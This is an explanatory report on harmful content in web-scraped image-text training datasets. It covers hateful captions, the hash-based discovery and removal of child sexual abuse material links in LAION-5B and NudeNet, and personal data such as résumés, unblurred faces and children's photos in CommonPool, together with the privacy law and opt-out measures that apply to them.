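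### Hateful captions beside harmless images

The auditors also checked whether LAION's NSFW score, which is based only on the image, identifies pairs with hateful text. They found slight correlations between that score and the captions' scores for hateful (0.227), targeted (0.215) and aggressive (0.076) text.

That undersells it. Nearly all pairs score close to zero on both scales, and a correlation across millions of such pairs can be low even when the rare high scores often coincide. The link is much clearer when the sample is split at 0.5, the NSFW threshold that LAION recommends:

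| Share of captions scoring above 0.5 | Image NSFW score 0.5 or more | Image NSFW score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | 0.00% |

A caption is 26 times as likely to be flagged as hateful if its image is flagged as unsafe. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.501 as the lowest hateful score beside an unsafe image. That cannot be right, because 91% of those captions score 0.25 or less.)

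Filtering by image leaves most of the flagged captions in place, because so few images are unsafe. About 5.4 million pairs in the full dataset would remain, or 0.24% of those whose images pass, which the auditors describe as "trace amounts". Between 56% and 69% of all captions flagged as hateful accompany an image that the filter would keep. The lower figure uses LAION's estimate that 2.9% of images are unsafe, and the higher uses the 1.7% implied by the auditors' own rates. False alarms are probably more common among these captions than among those of pornographic images, since a small error rate could account for most of the 0.24%. The auditors did find real cases when they read through the sample, including captions describing sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures.

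A smaller audit, *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025), shows the same pattern with different tools. It examined the 558,000 pairs used in the first stage of training LLaVA, an open vision-language model. A text classifier, Toxic-BERT, flagged 892 captions. Two AI models, one judging the images and the other reviewing those judgments, flagged 7,111 images for content such as nudity and weapons. These flags covered 7,531 different pairs, so 472 pairs must have had both a flagged caption and a flagged image. Captions were therefore flagged for 6.6% of the unsafe images, close to the 6.25% in LAION-2B-en, compared with 0.08% of the rest. The other 420 flagged captions, 47% of the total, accompanied images that were not flagged.

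Birhane and colleagues want builders to publish raw scores from several text and image detectors with each dataset instead of a single verdict. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could then filter more strictly than someone who wants stock photographs.

### Other classifiers

Birhane and colleagues asked other researchers to check whether their result holds with a different classifier, and named several candidates. Nobody seems to have done so for the comparison of the two datasets. The closest thing to a replication is by Girrbach and colleagues, who in 2025 ran pysentimiento on all of LAION-400M. They also found that hateful captions were much more common than targeted or aggressive ones. Using every caption removed the sampling error, which was already tiny, but not the classifier's errors, because they used the same classifier.

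Girrbach and colleagues found that many of the captions with high hateful scores were sexual, and that all three scores were higher for captions of images showing women. They connect this with the model's training on hate speech against women. Some of those captions are certainly misogynistic. Others may only use sexual words that the model learned to associate with misogyny. If so, the Hate Content Rate is partly a second measure of the dataset's pornography.

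Audits of other web captions have mostly used Detoxify, a family of open classifiers that includes Toxic-BERT. Its categories include general toxicity and "identity attack", which is the closest to hate speech. Gadre and colleagues ran it on a million captions while building CommonPool. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran it on the original captions of 16 million images from CommonPool, Conceptual 12M and a collection from Reddit, before replacing those captions with machine-written ones.

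| Captions | Audit | What the classifier looked for | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Birhane and colleagues | Hateful, targeted or aggressive | 0.5 | 0.298% |
| Common Crawl | Gadre and colleagues | Identity attack | 0.01 | 1.8% |
| Common Crawl | Gadre and colleagues | Identity attack | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Common Crawl | Gadre and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.1 | 3.6% |
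| Three filtered datasets | Singla and colleagues | Identity attack | 0.2 | 0.07% |
| Three filtered datasets | Singla and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.2 | 0.74% |
| LLaVA training data | Kanjula and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.8 | 0.16% |

Even without the lowest threshold, the shares range from 0.07% to 3.6%, and much of that range is due to differences in definition and cut-off. The 0.298% for LAION-400M and the 0.3% for identity attacks in Common Crawl match only by coincidence, because they come from different thresholds on different scales. Singla and colleagues' figures are low partly because all three of their sources had already been safety-filtered. At a threshold of 0.01, Detoxify flagged 35% of Gadre and colleagues' captions as insults, which is implausible for a collection made up largely of product names.

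Gadre and colleagues had no labelled captions to test against, so they chose the threshold of 0.1 by looking at examples. They noticed that Detoxify handled innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English poorly, and that some unsafe captions got through. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives examples of captions that remained in CommonPool, including one about filming someone in the shower with a hidden camera and one that is a rape threat. Both also passed a CLIP filter.

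Classifiers disagree even about the kind of text they were made for. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of tweets, scores from Google's Perspective API correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's but at only 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation tool. Alt-text is further from their training data. It is short, often ungrammatical, and may be hateful only in combination with its picture, as when the caption for a photo of a person names an animal.

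A model that reads the image and text together could in principle catch such cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested four vision-language models on a set of memes, half of them hateful. About 70% of the memes flagged by the most precise model, the small open model Qwen2-7B, were hateful, but it missed about two thirds of the hateful memes. It described one meme about a family trip to Mexico perfectly but failed to detect the cruelty in the joke. These results imply that it wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of the harmless memes. It should make fewer mistakes on ordinary captions, such as shop listings, which are easier to judge than memes. But at the same error rates, in a dataset where 0.15% of the pairs were hateful, only about one in 300 flagged pairs would be hateful.

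## Links to child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is much rarer in LAION-5B than pornography or hateful captions, and most auditors cannot view suspected images to confirm them. In the United States it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess such images, even by accident, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). People who suspected that the dataset linked to CSAM therefore had little to go on except odd captions. In August 2022 a user reported one to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist later wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

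David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a systematic search in September 2023 after a tip from another AI researcher, Alex Champandard. He published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

### Recognising an image without looking at it

This content is so rare that an ordinary classifier would have produced far more false alarms than correct hits. Thiel relied mainly on hashing, which looks for copies of images that child-protection organisations have already identified. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The organisations share lists of hashes, so a researcher can check whether an image is on a list without seeing it or possessing a copy.

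A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies an exact file. Any change to the file, even to one pixel, gives a completely different hash. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so near-identical pictures get near-identical hashes. A very simple one shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A smaller copy of the same photograph gives almost the same 64 digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of them.

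The user decides how many differences still count as a match. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random digits, two of them would differ in five places or fewer about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons, and in ten or fewer about once in 100 million. An unrelated picture checked against a list of 16 million hashes would then produce a false match about one time in 140,000 under the stricter limit and one time in seven under the looser one. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft service that Thiel used, is more sophisticated but can also produce false matches.

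In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained that his program sent only the address of each image to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched the image, calculated its hash and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. The program then passed the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. The staff could reject false matches and set aside images in which they could not judge the person's age. They were also needed to check images that were on no list but that Thiel's other software had flagged as possible abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that its researchers reported the addresses to C3P and to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children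 (NCMEC), so that the images could be removed from the websites hosting them.

### What the search found

According to 404 Media, which saw the report before publication, the dataset contained 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. That is about one suspected instance per 1.8 million pairs and one validated instance per 5.8 million. Some of the other 2,218 may also be CSAM, because C3P confirmed matches only "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Both totals count entries in the table, so an image that appears at several addresses is counted several times, and Thiel did find repeated copies.

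The press reported other numbers. The Verge's story, as reproduced in The Verge Today's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), gives 1,679, and 404 Media's article mentions "at least 2,000" in a passage about the method. Stanford's record for the report lists seven modifications between 21 December 2023 and April 2024, so reporters may have worked from different versions. The "many hundreds" in Thiel's abstract covers only known images, not the new ones that outside experts verified later. Later evidence supports the two main totals. LAION still cited 1,008 in August 2024, after months of contact with Thiel. He had given LAION a list of 3,114 distinct file hashes, which is consistent with 3,226 entries if some were copies of the same file.

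Thiel called the result a significant undercount. PhotoDNA accepted about five requests per second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion images would have taken 37 years. He therefore checked only hundreds of thousands of images, chosen because they seemed most likely to match. The lists of known images are also incomplete.

About 30% of the addresses that Thiel checked no longer worked, which hid more of the material. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, the original number would have been 1.43 times what he could find (1 / 0.7). They probably disappeared faster, because child-protection organisations work to get them taken down. If half had gone, the original number would have been twice what he could find. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true figure was two to five times what he found. That would be about 2,000 to 5,000 entries if he meant the validated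 ones, and 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant all the suspected ones.

Many of the images came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. According to Thiel, this is because platforms usually compare an image with the lists only when someone uploads it. An image uploaded before the platform began these checks, or before anyone added it to a list, can stay online for years, and Common Crawl then archives its address.

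### The withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION took down LAION-5B, LAION-400M and the datasets derived from them on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and said, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. It also asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. LAION had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter the same day, and later complained that Stanford should have told it first, as is normal when someone finds a security flaw. The complaint seems fair, since Thiel had been working on the problem for about three months.

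If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have obtained a list of them by comparing the new version with copies of the original dataset still in circulation. Thiel had initially expected to clean the dataset but gave up on the idea partly for this reason. LAION removed millions of other pairs at the same time so that a comparison would not reveal which links were illegal. It released the resulting dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

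LAION already had cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images, which researchers studying another security problem had calculated in early 2023. To find the links, it compared these hashes with lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. LAION's staff did not open any of the suspected links.

| Source of the list | Hashes | Matching links in LAION-5B |
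|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without double counting | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as validated. The total is higher because Thiel counted only working links to images that C3P had confirmed as CSAM or likely CSAM, whereas LAION removed every link that matched any list, working or not. Some matches may be harmless images from Thiel's list of suspected material. LAION also removed links to 399 photographs of children, none of them illegal, that Human Rights Watch had reported on privacy grounds.

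Both editions of Re-LAION-5B leave out all of these links. The "research" edition also leaves out about 65 million pairs whose image LAION's detector rated as very likely unsafe and whose caption contained suspicious words. The "research-safe" edition leaves out most sexual images, whatever their captions, for a total of about 176 million pairs removed. The research edition therefore keeps about 111 million pairs that the research-safe edition leaves out, many of them pornographic.

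LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners. It argues that the 1,228 links beyond Thiel's 1,008 are very likely dead, because Thiel used the same C3P data and would have found them if they had worked. This doesn't follow, because Thiel checked only a small part of the dataset, and a working link could have been outside that part or led to an image that C3P could not confirm.

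The upper bound does not cover all CSAM, or even all copies of known images. Cryptographic hashes miss any copy that differs slightly from the listed file, such as one a website has resized. They also miss images that disappeared before LAION calculated its hashes but that people who downloaded the dataset in 2022 could have received. Neither kind of hash can detect abuse images that nobody has yet reported.

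The overlap between the lists suggests how much the exact matching missed. C3P's and IWF's lists together matched at most 1,147 links, and Thiel's matched 1,714. The combined total is 2,236, so at most 625 links matched both Thiel's list and the charities' lists. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes therefore matched no more than 36% of Thiel's 1,714 links.

Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the two searches were independent, the total would be roughly

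(links in the first search × links in the second) / links in both = 1,147 × 1,714 / 625 ≈ 3,100

Some of Thiel's suspects were probably harmless, which makes this figure too high. Counting only the 1,008 validated links instead of all 1,714, and assuming they include all 625 shared links, lowers the estimate to about 1,850. But the searches were not independent, because Thiel also used lists from child-protection organisations. Images found by one search were more likely to turn up in the other, which makes the estimates too low. LAION was probably right that the dataset contained at most thousands of links to known CSAM, rather than tens of thousands. The matching doesn't support LAION's further claim that there were no more than one or two thousand, and it doesn't measure how many abuse images were not yet on any list.

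LAION accepted the main criticism of its original method. Thiel had argued that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION now advises anyone who collects images from the web to get hash lists from such organisations, because automatic filters alone are not reliable enough.

### Models trained on the original dataset

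The report concludes that anyone who had downloaded all the images in LAION-5B, even in late 2023, had thousands of illegal ones. It is harder to say which images a particular model was trained on, because developers usually used only part of the dataset and could download only the images whose links worked at the time. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel believes the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including images that LAION's detector had marked as unsafe. If so, their training data very probably included some abuse images.

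Researchers had assumed that image generators produce sexual images of children by combining what they learn from adult pornography with what they learn from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel's report concludes that the abuse images in the dataset probably have some influence on a model, but do not necessarily influence it "drastically" beyond its ability to combine the two. The few thousand abuse images are a tiny part of a training set with millions of pornographic pictures. However, Thiel searched the dataset and did not measure the effect of these images, which would require training one model with them and another without them.

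Repeated copies are a particular concern because a model trained on many copies of a picture is more likely to reproduce it, so its output may resemble a real victim. The harm to victims also does not depend on how much the images affect a model. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for any child whose abuse images have circulated, it matters to get them excluded from anywhere on the internet, including datasets.

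If models produce abuse images mainly by combining what they learn from pornography and from pictures of children, removing known abuse images will do little to stop them from producing new ones. A developer would have to exclude pornography, pictures of children, or both from the training data. Thiel recommended changes of this sort instead of deleting a list of links. The research-safe edition of Re-LAION-5B comes close to excluding pornography, but the research edition still contains both kinds of picture.

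Cleaning the dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that people had made thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, many to produce explicit images, and the report recommended that platforms stop distributing variants that lacked safeguards where feasible. By early September 2024, Runway had removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

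### Later finds

Thiel scanned only LAION's data, so his report did not show whether other datasets had the same problem. In 2025, C3P announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that at least one did. The dataset, NudeNet, has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic sites, and researchers use it to build software that detects nudity. C3P combined image matching with staff review and found nearly 680 images of known or suspected abusive material of minors. More than 120 showed victims who had been identified or were otherwise known to C3P. C3P did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so its count is also a minimum.

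NudeNet's rate is about one image in 1,000, well over a thousand times the rate of suspected material in LAION-5B. Much of the gap arises because NudeNet consists mostly of sexual images. But LAION's detector flagged about 180 million images as unsafe, and even if all 3,226 suspected entries were among them, the rate there would be only one in 56,000. NudeNet's sources may also have contained more abuse material. C3P could also search more thoroughly, because it had the image files and staff who were allowed to look at them.

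The website that had offered NudeNet since 2019 removed the images after C3P notified it. By then the dataset had spread widely through research. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had used the classifier. Some of the tools that researchers use to keep sexual images out of other datasets were therefore trained on abuse images.

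The largest reported find comes from a company's private data. Amazon made hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC in 2025 about suspected CSAM in material it had gathered to train AI models, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon said it found the images by comparing their hashes with those of known abuse images, and removed them before training. Almost all came from data obtained from outside the company, but Amazon did not say where. NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports because they did not show where the images came from or whether they were still online.

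Amazon's reports do not show how much CSAM was in its data. The company said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". It has not published that percentage or the number of images it scanned. By contrast, outsiders could search LAION's dataset themselves, and C3P could confirm the matches.

For months, many people also misunderstood what Amazon had reported. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick both for AI-generated images and for real abuse images found in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The press interpreted these reports as a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), pointed out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material,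 so at least 78% of the 485,000 reports did not involve it.

The total for the whole year is also uncertain. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cites NCMEC data showing just over 400,000. That is less than the 485,000 first reported for the half-year alone, so NCMEC may have changed how it counts AI-related reports. All of these figures are numbers of reports, not of distinct images.

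Other companies also search their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported potential CSAM in theirs. Anthropic said that it searches but has not reported any from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. NCMEC said that it received very few reports from companies other than Amazon, but that these were detailed enough to pass on to the police. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of reports reflects cleaner data, a stricter threshold or a less thorough search.

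### Permission to test

Hash matching lets developers search training data without viewing it, but testing whether a finished model can produce abuse images means trying to make them, which is illegal in many places. In Britain, criminal liability kept developers from running such tests, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse material* (2025). In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to allow them. The amendment would let ministers approve testers, such as the IWF, to examine models for weaknesses, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules to tackle child sexual abuse imagery* (2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

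The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In August 2026 this provision was not yet in force. Its wording seems to cover models tuned for this purpose, but not a general image generator merely because its training data included abuse images. Approved testers could check directly what such a generator can produce, which an audit of its training data cannot establish.

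## Personal information, faces and identity documents

Very few pairs in a web dataset link to illegal images, but many show or name real people, most of whom don't know they are in it. Hong and colleagues carried out the most thorough search for such personal information in their audit of CommonPool. They randomly sampled 12.8 million pairs, a thousandth of the pool, so each case they confirmed represents about a thousand in the whole.

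Much of the personal information in web images is text, such as the name on a scanned form, so the team ran the images through text-recognition software. They had tried four free programs on 100 images, and the best one, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words. They then ran the captions and the recovered text through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for fixed patterns, such as payment card numbers, and for words that are probably names or addresses.

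Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It flagged government identity numbers in 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Many of Presidio's hits were false, so these counts can't be reliably scaled up to all of CommonPool, which is about a thousand times larger than the sample. The team therefore counted only what they had confirmed by eye. They searched almost entirely in English.

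### Names, documents and locations

The team searched captions for full names alongside words for sexual orientation, religion or race, which European and Californian law treat as sensitive. They confirmed 142 such image-caption pairs, and all but three showed a face. One caption names a high-school student at a queer event, and the picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview. Other captions describe public figures, as in "first African American president", so not all 142 pairs expose private information.

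CommonPool's images include payment cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates belong to celebrities. The team does not give a count, so we don't know how common these documents are. They traced one social security number, in a military document, to a social media account in the same name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

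Cameras and phones also attach hidden Exif tags to photographs, which may record when and where someone took the picture. CommonPool's download program saves these tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag, but the program had garbled the location data. The team extracted it again for 5,000 images and found an exact latitude and longitude in 28.6%, which implies that the full pool has about 29 million images with exact coordinates. Around 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in their tags, though it may be the photographer's name rather than that of someone in the picture.

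### Counting résumés

Hong and colleagues' most careful count was of résumés, including cover letters. They searched the text in the images for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae", got 3,770 hits and could download 3,634 of them. Discarding illegible images, templates and obviously invented people left 805 documents. To check that a document described a real person, they looked for a public LinkedIn profile or news story with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They found a match for 168 documents.

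The central estimate for the full pool is therefore 168,000 résumé images. Allowing for chance, the team put the range at 136,000 to 200,000, and they report the bottom of this range as "at least 136,000".

The true number is probably much higher. The text recognition missed about a third of words, and the search terms missed most résumés in other languages. The 637 documents without a match may belong to real people who have a private profile or no profile. If all 805 documents were genuine, the estimate would be 805,000. About 14,000 other captions contained résumé-related words, too many for the team to check. If the same share of these were confirmed résumés as in the first search (168 of 3,634), they would add up to 650,000 more in the full pool.

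However, the estimate counts images, not people. The team found copies of 20 of the 168 résumés on several image-hosting sites, so the pool may well contain the same résumé more than once.

Most of the 168 résumés give contact details. A postal address appears on 112, and 11 of those are explicitly home addresses. Some list a date of birth, religion, disability, criminal record or passport number. A few include details of other people, such as a referee's phone number or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Job seekers want strangers to read their résumés, and some had posted theirs on LinkedIn, but many probably did not put them on the servers the images came from. Of the 168 images, 107 came from servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest, which mostly hold copies of pictures from other websites.

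### The faces that blurring missed

CommonPool's builders stored with each image the positions of boxes around the faces that SCRFD, a free face detector, had found. The download program uses these boxes to blur the faces. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring had little effect on the accuracy of models trained on the images. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can use the same boxes to cut them out.

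The builders' own tests had shown that SCRFD missed about one face in ten. To see how many people this left exposed, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's more accurate detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The team looked at all of them and found that 854 contained a real human face, 357 were drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false alarms. At that rate, the full pool would contain about 109 million images with real faces where SCRFD found none, and the team gives a range of 100 to 119 million.

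They also recorded what other information identified the people in those 854 images. The last column shows each count multiplied by 128,000, the ratio of the pool's size to the sample's.

| Images in which SCRFD found no face | In 100,000 images | In the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| With a real human face | 854 | 109 million |
| With a face and a location | 155 | 20 million |
| With a face and a name | 52 | 6.7 million |
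| With the face of a child clearly under 13 | 48 | 6.1 million |

The smaller counts are less precise. Given chance error alone, the true count for children could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 8 million. All four figures are minimums, because they exclude faces that both detectors missed and about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more.

Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 CommonPool images, and SCRFD missed every face in roughly one in twenty of those. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. But many others were clear, and some were profile pictures in screenshots that also showed the person's full name.

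Blurring every face would not make the dataset anonymous, because a caption can name the person in the picture. Models trained on the blurred images could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance, perhaps from hair, clothing and surroundings, or from faces that the SCRFD face detector missed.

### Children's photographs and medical records

Hong and colleagues found 315 pairs from websites certified for children's privacy. Only 14 of them showed a child's face, which would be about 14,000 in the full pool. That is far fewer than the six million unblurred images of children, because most photographs of children are on ordinary websites such as blogs, news sites and school pages. A keyword search found more serious cases, including a child's passport and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

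Human Rights Watch's *Brazil* (2024) reports 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and its *Australia* (2024) reports 190 of Australian children. One of the Australian photographs shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, and the researchers could not find this information anywhere else online. Another is a frame from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

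Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 pairs, under 0.0001% of the dataset, and says that its totals are probably large undercounts. The true numbers must be higher, but the totals can't be scaled up to estimate them, because the researchers must have looked where they expected to find children. If the pairs had been chosen at random, finding 190 pictures of Australian children among 5,850 pairs would imply that LAION-5B has 190 million such pictures, more than 30 for every child in the country.

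LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data exactly, and argued that the most effective protection was for children and their guardians to remove the pictures from the web. When it removed the 399 links, LAION said that only some of them had led to private information. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms the removal. The 720 in the title refers to children, and some pictures show several.

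Human Rights Watch links these photographs to the growing problem of sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren. According to its *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator received over 100 reports in the first three months of 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from schools' websites and social media. But someone making a deepfake needs only a picture of the victim and a capable image generator, and the picture need not have been in the training data. Removing 399 links therefore does little to protect those children from deepfakes, though it does stop LAION from distributing a table that connects a child's face with a name and a preschool.

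The best-known case involving an adult came to light in September 2022. A Californian artist known as Lapine uploaded a recent self-portrait to Have I Been Trained, a website that searches LAION-5B for similar images. It returned two before-and-after photographs of Lapine's face that a surgeon had taken in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). Lapine had signed a form that allowed the surgeon to use the photographs only privately. The surgeon died in 2018, and nobody knows how the photographs then reached the web. Ars Technica checked Lapine's records and found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset, but did not establish how many of those patients had agreed to publication.

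### Whether privacy law covers public data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. The builders of a web dataset cannot ask billions of strangers for consent, so they would normally have to claim a "legitimate interest" and weigh it against those people's rights and expectations. The GDPR forbids using data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters, with exceptions such as explicit consent, research with safeguards, or information that the person has "manifestly made public". The picture of the child in hospital would not qualify for the last exception unless the child, or someone acting for the child, had published it.

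The GDPR clearly applies to LAION, which is German, but it is less certain that it applies to CommonPool's builders. Hong and colleagues argue that it could, because scraping could count as monitoring people in Europe. They point to the multimillion-dollar fines against Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs from the web for facial recognition. Clearview is not a close precedent, because its product exists to identify people, while CommonPool's builders tried to hide the faces in their dataset.

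American state laws are narrower. California's law applies only to businesses above a certain size. It probably excludes the academics who built CommonPool, but not a large company that trains a model on it. Oregon's covers any organisation that handles the data of at least 100,000 residents, and has included many non-profits since July 2025. Both exempt "publicly available" information, which includes government records, widely distributed media and whatever people have made public themselves.

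Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption doesn't fit scraped datasets. Both laws require a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made the information public. Builders who collect billions of links automatically cannot have one, because they don't know who uploaded a picture, whether it was stolen, or who was supposed to see it. Hong and colleagues interpret "widely distributed media" as news and other deliberate publication, not everything that a search engine can find. They also argue that people lose privacy when someone gathers scattered public details in one place, because the difficulty of finding those details had protected them.

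In 2023, alexjc, a user of the hosting platform Hugging Face, demanded in *Legal issue(s)* that the platform take down LAION's datasets, saying they breached the GDPR. Another user replied that LAION had only copied what was freely available, had not organised it around individuals, and was doing much the same as Wikipedia or the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If such a copy were unlawful, this user argued, the whole internet might be too. This is a strong argument against requiring consent for every public page, since no search engine or archive could meet that requirement. alexjc answered that Wikipedia's editors review its pages, and that search engines and the Wayback Machine let people ask for removal. That answer supports letting people have their data removed from a dataset, but it doesn't justify banning the dataset's collection.

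The audit's findings suggest that the exemption covers some of CommonPool. News sites supplied about a third of the captions that gave someone's full name with their sexual orientation or religion, and some job seekers had posted their own résumés. Using a stolen medical photograph or a payment card of unknown origin would be much harder to defend. Hong and colleagues accept at one point that whether the exemption applies depends on how each item became public, but conclude elsewhere that CommonPool as a whole does not qualify.

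They also want state legislatures to exclude indiscriminately scraped data, all sensitive data and children's data from the exemption. They would have less need for this change if current laws clearly excluded such data. For the same reason, their claim that Oregon already requires parental consent for a child's data from a public website is doubtful. Oregon's definition of sensitive data covers only personal data, which the state defines to exclude publicly available information.

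### Opting out

People can ask for their data to be removed only if they know it is there. The most practical help is the website Lapine used. A group of artists called Spawning built it, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022). Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, has connected its site to Spawning's opt-out tool. But people must still suspect that they are in a dataset, search for themselves and make a request, and they may have to repeat this for every company that has a copy. Strangers can also use a tool that finds people by their faces to look for them.

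When a friend of Lapine's asked LAION how to remove the photographs from its dataset, an engineer replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, LAION had a removal form for Europeans, but acted on requests only if the entry linked the picture to a name, address or similar detail. Lapine's photographs had no name attached, which had protected the artist's privacy but would probably have caused a removal request to fail.

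LAION's current policy, in *Questions, answered*, seems broader, since it lets people request removal if the picture shows them. LAION still says that a name in the alt-text is not personal data when the picture shows something else. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's definition, because a caption with someone's name and illness is about an identifiable person whatever the picture shows. It is also unclear how well the form works. In 2023 alexjc complained that LAION had not processed any removal requests in over a year, and nobody in the discussion confirmed or refuted this. LAION also cannot delete old versions that other people share.

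Removing pictures at the source, as LAION advises, prevents future downloads because its datasets contain only links. Many pictures have disappeared from CommonPool this way. Of the 2.7 million links that failed in Hong and colleagues' sample, 1.5 million were to websites from which no image would download. One such site, which accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool, or about 50 million pairs, now shows visitors a login page. But the captions and any links to copies on other websites remain in the dataset, and earlier users keep the images they downloaded. People like Lapine also have no control over the website that hosts their pictures.

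Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl follows these files, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites restricted AI crawlers only later. CommonPool's download program does not check the files again. It does skip images that a site has tagged to opt out, and these made up 51,000 of the failed links.

All these tools leave the work to the people in the dataset or to the websites. Builders could do more before release, as Google's team did when it replaced people's names in Conceptual 12M with a placeholder. CommonPool's builders blurred faces but did not search for email addresses or social security numbers. Such a search would have missed some, but a builder with billions of pairs can discard the ones flagged by mistake without losing much. Hong and colleagues also recommend that builders measure how well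 their privacy filters work before releasing a dataset.

Removing personal data from a trained model is harder still. OpenAI offers to keep a person's details out of ChatGPT's answers (*Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*), which is not the same as deleting them from the training data. Anthropic says it has limited ability to find a particular person's information in its training data when someone makes a request.

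## Gender, race and ethnicity of the people shown

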